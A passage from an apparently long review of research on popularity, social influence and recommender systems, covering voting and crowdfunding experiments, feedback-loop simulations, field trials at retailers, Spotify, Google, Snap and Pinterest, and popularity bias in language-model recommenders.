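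Readers had corrected negative votes on the news site, but such votes had a lasting effect on Reddit, where users submit links and vote on them. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to Reddit posts and comments and checked the scores four days later. Among 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. Among more than 96,000 comments, an up-vote had no clear effect on the average score, and a down-vote lowered it by 37%.

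The ordering of the items may explain some of the difference. The news site ordered comments by time, so a vote could have an effect only through how readers reacted to it. On Reddit, a vote also moves an item up or down the page, and the site displayed only the top 200 comments by default, so an early downvote might leave a comment with fewer readers who could offset it. Glenski and Weninger's averages also depend on a small number of extremely successful posts, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

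An item's score can rise by a quarter without moving it above a better item. For example, a comment that would have scored 12 points might score 15 and still rank below a better comment with 20. These experiments show that luck changes scores, but they were not designed to measure how often it changes which item ranks first.

### Donations, ratings and signatures

In 2014, van de Rijt and three co-authors gave away larger amounts of success on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*).

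Researchers picked 200 new Kickstarter projects that had no backers and donated to half of them. SUNY reported that about 70% of the projects they supported went on to attract other donors, compared with 35% of the rest. Gaskell's *Success breeds success with crowdfunding* gives the second figure as 39%. Projects that received four donations later drew about eight times as many donations from strangers as projects that received none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects that received one, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers' donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

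Effects on the other sites were smaller. Epinions reviews that started with four positive ratings collected 19% more positive ratings from other people than reviews that started with none, but 9% fewer than reviews that started with one. The 2014 test on Change.org found no significant effect with 200 petitions. When van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions, signatures rose with the number the researchers had added. The effect was small, and *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* concludes that visible signature counts may play only a minor part in whether a petition succeeds.

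The Kickstarter result suggests that a platform could remove most of the disadvantage of starting with nothing by giving new items a small, temporary boost. Going from no donations to one seems to matter a great deal, and going from one to four much less. The result doesn't show that the boosted projects were good, because the researchers chose them at random and a dull project also benefits from a first donation.

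### How a false lead shrinks

Van de Rijt later argued that experiments of this kind, including his own, had made people too pessimistic about popularity. An inferior option A stays ahead of a better option B only if the next person's probability of choosing A is at least as high as A's share of past choices. If A has 95% of past choices and the next person has a 55% chance of picking it, the crowd has influenced that person considerably, but A's share still falls. Each person after that sees a weaker signal than the one before.

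Many classic experiments look different by this test. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched another. When everyone before them had given the same wrong answer, 37% of answers were wrong too. When one earlier person had given the right answer, the figure dropped to 9%, so such errors would die out quickly in a longer sequence of people. In a wine tasting, four earlier tasters had supposedly preferred a wine containing vinegar to a clean one, but only 17% of participants agreed.

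Van de Rijt also split each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. With the songs in random order, the average correlation between downloads and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he found for people choosing independently. With the songs sorted by downloads, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choices, and in one of the eight worlds it fell. Popularity was therefore still moving closer to quality when the experiment stopped, and the remaining gap was larger where popular songs were easier to reach.

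Salganik and Watts had reported that inequality and unpredictability were roughly stable by the end, and expected little change from a longer run. The disagreement is mostly about what to measure, since Salganik and Watts looked at the size of each song's share and van de Rijt looked at the order of the songs. A chart can rank songs correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them, which matters more to the bands than to listeners.

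To see a false lead fully corrected, van de Rijt ran an experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They chose between two options on each of seven questions about topics such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. People who saw no counts of earlier choices picked the weaker option 31% to 41% of the time. Others saw counts that began with a false lead of about 93% for the weaker option. The first hundred of them chose the weaker option about half the time, and by the end the better option had a majority on all seven questions.

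How long a correction takes depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. Suppose the chance of choosing A is a weighted average of private taste and past choices:

chance of choosing A = (1 − w) × q + w × s

Here q is the share of people who would choose A if left alone, s is A's share of choices so far, and w is the weight given to the crowd's choices. If w is below 1, s moves towards q from any starting point, so in this simple case the better option always ends up with the larger share. But this happens slowly when w is close to 1, because the gap between s and q is proportional to the total number of choices raised to the power −(1 − w). If q is 15% and the first 100 choices are 95 for A and 5 for B, B takes the lead after about 420 more choices when w = 0.5, and after about 390,000 more when w = 0.9.

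The market may have time to correct a bestselling book's popularity, but not that of a post on X, which the recommender drops after 48 hours, or a video that competes with thousands of newer ones by the end of the week. Van de Rijt points out that people who manipulate counts can profit before the market corrects itself.

### When people see only what is popular

Every participant in van de Rijt's main test could see both options, but a recommender does not guarantee this. He therefore gave another 550 people a restricted version, in which each person saw only the options that two randomly drawn earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, B did not appear and the computer recorded another choice for A. On two of the seven questions, the worse option now kept its lead permanently.

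A little algebra shows how much the restriction changes. If A's share is s, and people who see both options pick A with probability p, the chance that the next recorded choice is A is

s² + 2s(1 − s)p

This is larger than s only if p is above one half. On the two questions with lock-in, p was 54% and 55%, because the visible counts had pushed some people towards A. On the other five it was 43% or lower, so B could still gain, but only extremely slowly. At A's initial share of 93%, about 87% of participants would get no choice. Even with p at 43%, the next recorded choice would be A 92% of the time, compared with 43% if everyone could see both.

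Lock-in therefore required both that popularity decided what people saw and that counts influenced what they chose. According to the formula, if the counts had been hidden, p should have stayed near its natural level of 30% to 40%, and B would eventually have recovered. Van de Rijt did not run the restricted version without counts, so this prediction was not tested.

Music Lab users saw 48 names with a number beside each and chose what to play. In a modern feed that plays one video after another, the ranking algorithm chooses, and viewers see the like count, if there is one, only after the video has started. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity mattered when people chose what to try. Users of such a feed don't make that choice, so the reassuring results about people who resist the crowd may not apply to them. In models of ranking by popularity, such as that of Ciampaglia and colleagues,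 outcomes can drift away from quality even when no count is visible.

Music Lab does not isolate the effect of ranking. The average Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to 0.50 when songs were shown in a sorted list instead of random order, but the page layout changed at the same time, and no world sorted its songs by popularity while hiding the numbers. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that compared several orderings of social media posts. Ordering by votes produced inconsistent winners that depended on small early differences. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it showed people a lot of uninteresting posts.

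### Links that Reddit overlooked

Self-correction also requires that somebody sees the item again. Reddit offers a natural test, because different people often submit the same link at different times. In 2013 the computer scientist Eric Gilbert studied links that had become very popular there and found that users had overlooked 52% of them when they first appeared.

The links were the same in the failed and successful submissions, which is good evidence that early neglect is a poor indicator of quality. However, a later submission may have had a better headline or come at a busier hour. Gilbert's figure also leaves out good links that never became popular, either because nobody posted them again or because they failed every time.

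Good links that never succeed could be numerous. Suppose a good link has a 30% chance of catching on each time it is posted, and people post it up to three times, stopping once it succeeds. About 66% of good links then succeed, and 54% of those will have failed at the first attempt, which is close to what Gilbert found. The other 34% never succeed. These numbers are invented, and a different rate of reposting would change them. But whenever some good links never succeed, the share of all good links that succeed at once must be lower than the 48% in the record, because the record contains only links that eventually succeeded.

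The overlooked links were items that few people had seen, and a second showing was enough to rescue many of them.

### When unpredictable success makes trials valuable

Trying out items has no value if everyone already knows which ones are good. Suppose 100 bands want to release an album and ten of the albums would be hits. A record industry with perfect foresight releases those ten, and another 20 releases add no more hits. An industry that cannot predict hits at all gets, on average, one from its first ten releases and two more from the next 20.

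Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel applied this reasoning to real music in a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Digital recording and distribution had made releases so cheap that the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. The usual way to value such growth is to rank products by their actual popularity and estimate what the bottom two thirds are worth to listeners. That value is small because hardly anyone plays them. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead ranked music by the popularity that could have been predicted before release. Some of the unpromising releases became hits, and counting them made the estimated benefit of the extra music many times larger.

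Their estimate relies on a model of demand and treats an album's success as a sign of how much people value it. The Music Lab results are a reason for caution about the second assumption. Salganik and Watts (2009) tested how well someone who knew exactly what the independent group had chosen could predict the songs' market shares in a sorted-list world. The prediction error was only 16% smaller than for a guess that all 48 songs would do equally well. The improvement was 38% when the experiment was repeated with older listeners. Much of the unpredictability therefore came from something other than hidden differences in quality, and further research on the songs could not have removed it.

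Whether a platform should run more trials depends on why hits are unpredictable. If 50 new songs would each please 8% of listeners and chance makes one of them a hit, nobody can predict which one, but listeners lose nothing by missing the other 49. More trials would only spread success among more bands. If the songs would instead please anywhere from 1% to 15% of listeners and nobody can tell which is which, a trial can find one that pleases nearly twice as many listeners as the average song. Hits would look equally unpredictable in both markets' sales charts, but the platform can tell the markets apart by showing each song to a random group of listeners without popularity counts and comparing the like rates.

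## Simulations and platform data on what users see

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same 48 songs. A recommender gives each user a different list, so it can change both how varied each person's choices are and how evenly attention spreads over the catalogue. These two quantities can move in opposite directions.

### Individual variety and overall concentration

Suppose a service has four users and four shows, A to D. The table gives three possible outcomes. As before, a Gini coefficient of 0 means every show gets the same number of views.

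| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Shows per user | Gini coefficient across shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | A | B | C | D | 1 | 0 |
| Same suggestions for everyone | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 0.5 |
| Different suggestions for each user | A, B | B, C | C, D | D, A | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a service offers four shows, A to D, and each user watches one, with views spread evenly across the four. If the service starts suggesting A and B to everyone and users watch both, each user watches twice as many shows as before, but C and D lose their whole audience. This example comes from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had already shown that recommenders can produce this pattern by leading each person to new products but everyone to the same ones. Conversely,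 if the service withdrew its suggestions and users went back to one show each, individual variety would halve and views would spread evenly again.

Neither quantity measures how good the shows are. If A and B are the best shows for everyone, the concentrated outcome serves users well. But the distinction matters for less popular creators, because their share of the audience can shrink even while users feel they are discovering more.

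### An early simulation of the feedback loop

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a recommender that learns from choices it has already influenced. They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Each user then picked one item they had not picked before, namely the one with the highest value of

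(position in the list)^(−0.8) × appeal

The users can judge an average of 98% of an item's value in advance, and this part is called its appeal. Position still strongly affects what they pick. An item in tenth place needs about six times the appeal of the item in first place before a user will choose it.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders, which ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by matrix factorization (the classic method that gives each user and item a list of numbers). They also tested a random order and an ideal recommender that knows how much each user truly values each item. To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users who have each chosen 50 items, 20 of them in common, score 20/80, or 0.25. The choices of people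 with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the benchmark was the overlap under the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap between similar users rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept growing under every recommender except the random one. Between randomly paired users, ranking by popularity raised the overlap most and ranking by attributes raised it least.

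The evidence on utility is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Choices became more alike without a matching gain in utility, and the users who fell furthest short of the utility they would get from a recommender that makes no mistakes generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. A likely reason is that the recommenders fitted people with unusual tastes badly and steered them towards the choices of others. But this comparison doesn't show that users would be better off without recommendations.

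Much of this result comes from the steep effect of position, which lets the recommender override fairly large differences in taste. The rule against repeats adds to it, because users cannot go back to a favourite and must choose something else from the list. The simulated platform mixed new items into every list, so a shortage of new items was not the cause.

Matrix factorization and ranking by attributes made users' choices overlap about equally, but matrix factorization spread choices less evenly across items, so overlap alone did not determine concentration. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the logged choices to offset the recommender's influence on them. Reweighting could raise utility while reducing overlap, which suggests that correcting the data may help without a rule favouring unpopular items.

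### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, simulates users who can choose the same item more than once, as people do when they buy coffee every month or replay a favourite band. The simulation starts from six months of real data on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It then covers the next 24 months, with each user making as many choices a day as the real person had.

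Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The adoption rate was the fixed probability that a user followed the recommender for a given choice and picked from its top 20 items. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a set made up of widely popular items (40%), the user's own most frequent choices (40%) and items the user had never tried (20%). The recommender retrained every month on the growing log of choices.

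After the two years, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied histories. The difference was large on Last.fm with all eight recommenders but small on Amazon, where some recommenders slightly reduced variety at intermediate adoption rates.

Purchases on Amazon usually became more concentrated as adoption of recommenders rose. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across items increased from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee purchases were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. On Last.fm, concentration changed little and followed no steady pattern.

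With the adoption rate held fixed, however, individual variety fell throughout the 24 months under every recommender, so Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain from higher adoption "illusory". That seems too strong, because variety also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender. Something else in the model must therefore cause at least part of the decline. The most likely cause is the way users choose for themselves. Most of their options are already popular or already favourites, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The recommender's own effect is the difference in variety between adoption rates at a given date, and on Last.fm variety was still greater at higher adoption rates after two years.

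The way variety is measured may also explain some of the decline. The measure is a Gini coefficient of how evenly a person's choices are spread over the items they have chosen at least once, with 0 being the most varied. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each scores 0, while someone who plays a favourite 62 times and 19 other artists twice each scores 0.57, which counts as much less varied. As a history grows longer, favourites take up a larger share of it, so the score worsens even if the person keeps trying new things. The score can also improve without any discovery. On Last.fm, SpectralCF improved individual users' scores, but hardly any artist gained new listeners. Users had only spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

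How much concentration grew depended heavily on the recommender. On Amazon, it grew most sharply under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. In tests before the simulation began, these three recommended only 2%, 7% and 4% of the catalogue, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF's 2% is about 25 of 1,448 items, so concentration was almost inevitable once everyone followed its lists. The most accurate recommender on Amazon, SGL, covered 71% of the catalogue, so accuracy did not require such narrow lists.

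The simulation cannot show whether users lost anything, because it doesn't measure how much they value an item. The simulated users accept recommendations in proportion to the recommender's own scores.

### Whether a correction for popularity lasts

A platform that sees concentration growing can rerank its lists to favour less popular items, but the feedback loop might undo the correction. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach tested this in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), using four public datasets of films, music and consumer products. They ran eight personalised recommenders for 50 rounds. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and usually rated it about four out of five before the recommender retrained.

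Nearly all the recommenders made the simulated users' choices more concentrated over time. The users had no preferences among the items on their lists, so the increase came from the recommenders and the data they started with.

Holzleitner and colleagues then tried two corrections. One favours items outside the "short head", the smallest group of items that accounts for 80% of past ratings. The other matches each user's recommendations to the mix of popular and unpopular items in that user's history. On a dense film dataset, both kept the average popularity of recommendations lower for all 50 rounds, but only at high settings (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On a sparse dataset of product ratings, they often had little effect.

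These results are more encouraging than the simulations that Stoecker and colleagues cite, in which remedies failed after many rounds, but they depend on simulated users who give a good rating to every obscure item they pick. Real users would dislike some of those items, and the retrained model might then stop recommending them. Like a popularity penalty, the corrections also help films that people saw on their lists and ignored as much as films that few people saw there.

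### Recommendations at a large retailer

Live experiments observe real customers instead of relying on these assumptions. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week trial in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw product pages without recommendations. One smaller, randomly chosen group saw a panel of "people who viewed this item also viewed" recommendations, and another saw a panel of "people who purchased this item also purchased" recommendations.

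Both panels made sales more concentrated, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. Lee and Hosanagar mostly counted sales by narrow product category, such as speakers or desktop computers. With the purchase panel, the top category's share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's combined share from 10.0% to 14.5%. Concentration was higher in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys but did not change in clothing.

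The variety of items each person bought did not change consistently, but the trial could not measure this well because most buyers bought only one item. Purchase patterns suggest how sales can become more concentrated without individuals buying a narrower range. Customers with the purchase panel bought from more categories than those without it, but similar customers branched out into the same ones. With the panel, more film buyers bought from several genres, and comedy's share of film sales was 11 percentage points larger than the top genre's share without it.

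The purchase panel raised the number of items per buyer by 5%, and sales rose in both the most and least popular categories. But niche products can lose market share even when their sales rise. For example, if recommendations raised sales of popular products from 900 units to 948 and sales of niche products from 100 to 102, the niche share of the market would fall from 10% to 9.7%.

A small maker who needs to cover costs may welcome the two extra sales, but a maker who competes for attention, shelf space or investment may care more about the lost share. The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the evidence for concentration. Lee and Hosanagar compared running totals of sales, starting with the least popular category. Neighbouring totals contain many of the same sales, so the test probably makes the niche gain look more certain than it is.

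The panels retrained every three days, but they used 60 days of data from the whole site, and most of the site's users saw no panel. The trial was therefore a much better measure of the effect of introducing a recommender than of the long-run effect of its feedback loop.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite effect on concentration. Their experiment ran for two weeks in 2019 with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, none of whom had played a podcast on the service before. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" with ten suggestions. For half the users, these were the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the others, a neural network chose the podcasts based on demographic data and the music each person listened to.

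| | Most popular in the user's group | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Users who played at least one podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Podcasts played per user | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most-played podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 |

Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcasts played per user by about 29% and spread the plays more evenly. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have played a podcast anyway played slightly fewer.

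With personalised suggestions, each listener's choices became less varied. Among people who played at least one podcast, a standard measure of spread across categories such as comedy and true crime was 11.5% lower. Listeners also differed more from each other. This resembles the change in the four-user example when the service withdraws its identical suggestions.

The fall in individual variety should be read cautiously, because the typical listener played only one or two podcasts. When a podcast belongs to several categories, each play is split among them, so one play of a show that is both comedy and education looks more varied than one play of a pure comedy show. The personalised lists may have contained more single-category shows, and Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from this.

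Their case for caring about individual variety rests on an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020). It found that users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. People who love music might both listen more widely and stay longer, so varied listening may not be the cause.

The effects of the Spotify experiment shrank quickly once it ended. The personalised suggestions stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a feedback loop, where the system keeps learning from how users respond to them.

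### The baseline changes the verdict

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether personalised recommendations concentrate attention, but they also used different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, so their control group found products by searching and browsing. Holtz and colleagues compared personalised lists with popularity lists, which recommend the same ten shows to everyone in a demographic group. Almost any personalised list would spread attention more evenly than popularity lists do.

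Whether personalisation helps or harms niche creators depends on what it is compared with. Suppose niche items get 30% of views when a service recommends nothing, 25% when it personalises and 10% when it shows a chart of hits. Personalisation then lowers the niche share by 5 percentage points compared with no recommendations, but raises it by 15 points compared with the chart.

The baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the experiments also differed in their algorithms, products and measures of diversity. Holtz and colleagues, who focused on podcast categories, suggest that the choice of measure could matter. But it cannot account for the difference alone, because they also calculated the same kind of Gini coefficient as Lee and Hosanagar, for individual podcasts, and it fell.

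The right baseline depends on what the service would otherwise do. Lee and Hosanagar rejected a popularity list as a baseline because a shopper looking at speakers has no use for the shop's overall bestsellers, and they knew of no retailer that recommends products this way. A popularity list makes more sense for people who have never played a podcast, since services often show new users popular items.

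Most large platforms already personalise, so neither baseline matches the decision they face. They need to know what would happen if their existing recommender gave some of its showings to other items. The retail trial shows that one kind of recommender favours popular products, but not that showing unpopular ones more often would leave users better off. The Spotify experiment suggests that better matching can move attention away from the biggest hits without any rule that rewards items for being unpopular.

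### Language models as recommenders

Some services now use a language model to choose what to recommend. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways such a model can acquire popularity bias. It can absorb popularity patterns from a service's logs if engineers tune it on them. Even without tuning, it relies on associations with popularity from its original training text.

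*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how training text affects models' judgements of popularity, using OLMo, an open model family whose training text is public. The models' judgements matched how often the text mentioned a subject more closely than they matched the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. The pattern was strongest in larger models and also held for obscure subjects.

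A language model can favor a popular option even when a less popular one is correct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia data. One of its measures subtracts the popularity of the correct option from that of the option the model picked. The bias was strongest on a question set called "Popular Trap", while on another called "Reverse Control" the models' more popular picks tended to be correct. The Wikipedia scores were a reasonable stand-in for the models' own familiarity with the options, with an average correlation of 0.70. But these questions have correct answers, so the test does not measure how often a model would recommend a blockbuster to someone who would prefer a lesser-known film.

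The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that untuned language models often have a weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, though they can also amplify existing biases. *LBR* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured popular items more strongly after tuning. These findings are consistent if much of the bias comes from the service's own logs, which an untuned model was not trained on.

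*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes that language models still have a popularity bias. Its test divides items into those that appear more and less often than average, and compares the share of less popular items among the model's correct and incorrect predictions. A model that doesn't recommend popular items too often may still make more mistakes about obscure ones because it has less information about them, so the test cannot fully separate bias from ignorance. In January 2026, *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* still described research on popularity bias in these recommenders as underdeveloped.

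Language models also change which items a platform knows little about. Suppose an online bookshop adds a famous novel and a self-published one on the same day. Neither has been shown to users yet, so a rule based on past showings would give both the same number of trial showings. But the model's training text may contain thousands of reviews of the famous novel and nothing about the self-published one. The model would have only a description of the self-published book, so trial showings would be more useful for that book.

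## Field experiments on exploration

Platforms usually test changes to their recommenders with live experiments, which measure the losses from trial showings well but miss most of the benefits. Engineers at several large platforms have therefore designed experiments that also record effects on the catalogue.

### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

An ordinary A/B test splits only the users, so both groups benefit from whatever either one discovers. Suppose a music service with 20 million listeners plays trial songs to 1 million of them and compares them with another million who get none. The trials lower enjoyment in the treatment group by 1%. They also uncover some good songs, which the service then plays to everybody, raising enjoyment by 0.1% in both groups. The test still shows a loss of 1%. But if all 20 million listeners heard trial songs, the service might uncover 20 times as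 many good ones. Those would raise enjoyment by about 2%, which would outweigh the loss.

The trial's small size adds to the problem, because a twentieth of the listeners can find only about a twentieth of the good songs.

The groups usually share training data as well. The recommender learns about similar songs from reactions to a new one, and applies what it learns to everyone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm benefits from data the other collected. They found signs of it in a test on a global recommender that boosted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with the promoted content was higher where people's earlier choices had overlapped more with those in the boosted countries.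 That overlap was not randomly assigned, so other similarities between the countries could explain part of the pattern.

This problem mostly concerns what a system learns about items. Learning about one user's taste mainly benefits that user, so an ordinary test can detect the benefit.

### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

At Google, Su and colleagues dealt with the leak by dividing the videos too. They randomly assigned equal percentages of users and videos to each group, for example 5% of each, and showed users only videos from their own group. All of a creator's videos went to the same group. The percentages had to match so that the experiment resembled a full launch on a small scale. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, they would barely affect it.

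The control group got the ordinary recommender, and the treatment group got the version with reserved places for fresh and tail videos. A video lost this help at the graduation threshold, a set number of positive reactions. Su and colleagues then counted how many videos did well without it, using a measure called the discoverable corpus:

Discoverable Corpus @ X, Y = number of items that get more than X positive reactions within a period Y after the help has ended

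The count starts after graduation, so a video cannot qualify merely because the platform kept giving it reserved places. The table shows how many more videos succeeded in the treatment group than in the control group.

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
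| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Many of the extra early successes never passed 10,000 reactions. Assuming that every video that did had also passed 100 in its first week, an extra early success was only about 40% as likely as an ordinary one to pass 10,000. This makes sense if the ordinary recommender already finds many of the best new videos. Among videos that passed 10,000 reactions, those in the treatment group reached 1 million and 10 million at least as often as those in the control group, so exploration found some videos with very broad appeal.

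The two groups had equal shares of users, and it is hard to believe that one group watched 50% more video than the other. The new hits probably took most of their audience from other videos, such as older hits. This experiment is strong evidence that exploration changes which videos succeed, but it measured effects on the catalogue, not whether viewers preferred the new hits to the videos they replaced.

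### Hiding part of the catalogue

To test whether a larger catalogue benefits users, Su and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a smaller one. For four weeks, the platform hid a random share of all videos from each user in the treatment groups. The hidden videos stayed the same for any one user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform. The retrieval systems nominated extra videos to make up for the hidden ones. With 20% hidden, for example, a system that normally nominated 100 videos would nominate 125, and about 100 would remain for ranking.

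The outcome was the number of satisfied daily active users, meaning people who used the platform that day and had interactions that a survey-based model predicted to be satisfying. This number fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the discoverable corpus.

*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test by engineers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Hiding a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer lowered total viewing time by about 1.2%. Hiding 5% had no detectable effect, but the margin of error was about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small loss. Viewers evidently found close substitutes for most of what they could no longer see.

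### From a larger catalogue to satisfied users

Su and colleagues found that reserved places enlarge the discoverable corpus and that a smaller corpus leaves fewer users satisfied. They conclude from these two results that exploration raises satisfaction in the long run, but neither experiment tested both steps together.

The removal test hid popular and obscure videos in equal proportion, whereas exploration adds videos that the recommender had overlooked. Losing a tenth of all videos, including some favourites, could hurt users more than gaining a tenth more through exploration would help them. Su and colleagues considered hiding only exploratory videos, but the result would then have depended on which exploration system chose them.

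They also warn that the relation may be linear only within a certain range of catalogue sizes, and that a larger catalogue may eventually stop helping. The removal test covered only reductions, whereas reserved places increased the discoverable corpus by about 50% to 120%.

A model by Shen and colleagues gives an idea of how the line might bend. It assumes that viewers watch the best match available and that exceptionally good matches are rare but not vanishingly so. If the platform keeps a share *p* of the catalogue, viewing time falls to

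p^(1/α)

of its original level. Shen and colleagues estimated α at 14.9 for viewing time. Hiding 10% of the catalogue then costs about 0.7%. A straight line through that result would imply that doubling the catalogue adds 7%, but extending the formula to *p* = 2 gives only 4.8%. Even this assumes that the added videos are as good on average as the existing ones.

The chain also leaves out the cost of exploration, because the removal test had no reserved places that displaced other videos.

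Platforms often predict long-run effects from something they can measure sooner, as Su and colleagues do with catalogue size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants generally agreed that such predictions work well only between experiments of the same kind. A relation learned from hiding videos may therefore not apply to reserved places. The surest way to find out would be to run a long experiment with reserved places and measure satisfaction directly.

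Splitting the catalogue also changes the conditions of the test. Shen and colleagues gave two groups of viewers the same recommender but different amounts of content. Viewers who could see only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new and little-tested posts than viewers who could see 70%, and they watched 19.0% fewer of these posts to the end. The effect on the whole feed was roughly a tenth as large. In Su and colleagues' experiment, both groups had equally small catalogues, so most of this loss should cancel out when the groups are compared. But in a small catalogue, a newly discovered video has fewer strong competitors for each viewer, so it may succeed more easily than it would after a full launch.

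### Direct benefits to users

Su and colleagues also tested the neural linear bandit, which adds random variation to uncertain scores, in an ordinary experiment that split only the users. The experiment ran for six weeks with 0.3% of the platform's traffic in each group. Positive reactions rose by 1.5% for videos published within the past hour and by 2.6% for those from the past three days. Users reacted positively to videos on 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

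Both groups used the same catalogue, so a larger catalogue cannot explain the difference in satisfaction. Su and colleagues suggest that the bandit introduced people to new interests and that viewers of short videos like fresh content. In a separate test that also split the catalogue, the bandit increased the number of videos passing 100 later reactions by 5.33% and the number passing 1,000 by 5.66%. These gains are about a twentieth and a tenth, respectively, of those from reserved places. The bandit had a measured benefit to users, but it changed the catalogue far less than reserved places, which more than doubled early successes.

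Exploration can also give the recommender better training data. Su and colleagues trained one model only on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another only on data from users who had not. Each model then served other users through the ordinary recommender, without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data produced higher satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. This is their most direct evidence of a long-run benefit, though the users who benefited had not received the exploratory recommendations themselves.

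### Pinterest without new content

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running experiment at Pinterest, a service where people browse and save images and products. One group of users sees only content that existed when the experiment began. The other group also sees newer content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount at random from that group's catalogue. Any difference in engagement should then come from how new the content is, not the number of items available.

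Exploration reportedly reduced engagement at first, but better retention later outweighed the loss. In 2025, new content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%. The reported ratios imply much smaller gains in other sessions, about 3.5% in North America and 2.2% elsewhere.

This tests the value of new content to users more directly than removing random videos does, but it compares new content with none at all. Because shops change their stock, shoppers who could see only old products would be badly served however the platform explored. The change over time is more informative about exploration. Pinterest has been improving its exploration system since 2024, and impressions of fresh content have risen by 350%. Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in successful sessions from new content grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. Better exploration probably contributed, but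 the supply of new content may also have changed.

Gudmundsson and colleagues considered splitting the catalogue as Google did, but decided against it because dividing all the content across search, the home feed and related items would have taken too many resources. Users would also have seen only a fraction of the catalogue, so their behaviour would have been a poor predictor of how users would respond to a full launch.

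Pinterest's rule for ending a trial separates little-known items from unpopular ones. A trial ends when an item has collected enough positive reactions, or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a set level. An item that many people have seen and ignored therefore gets no further promotion, whereas the tail rule that Su and colleagues used could still admit it. Pinterest's results support exploring little-known items, but give no reason to keep promoting items that have failed a fair trial.

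### New releases and unfamiliar music

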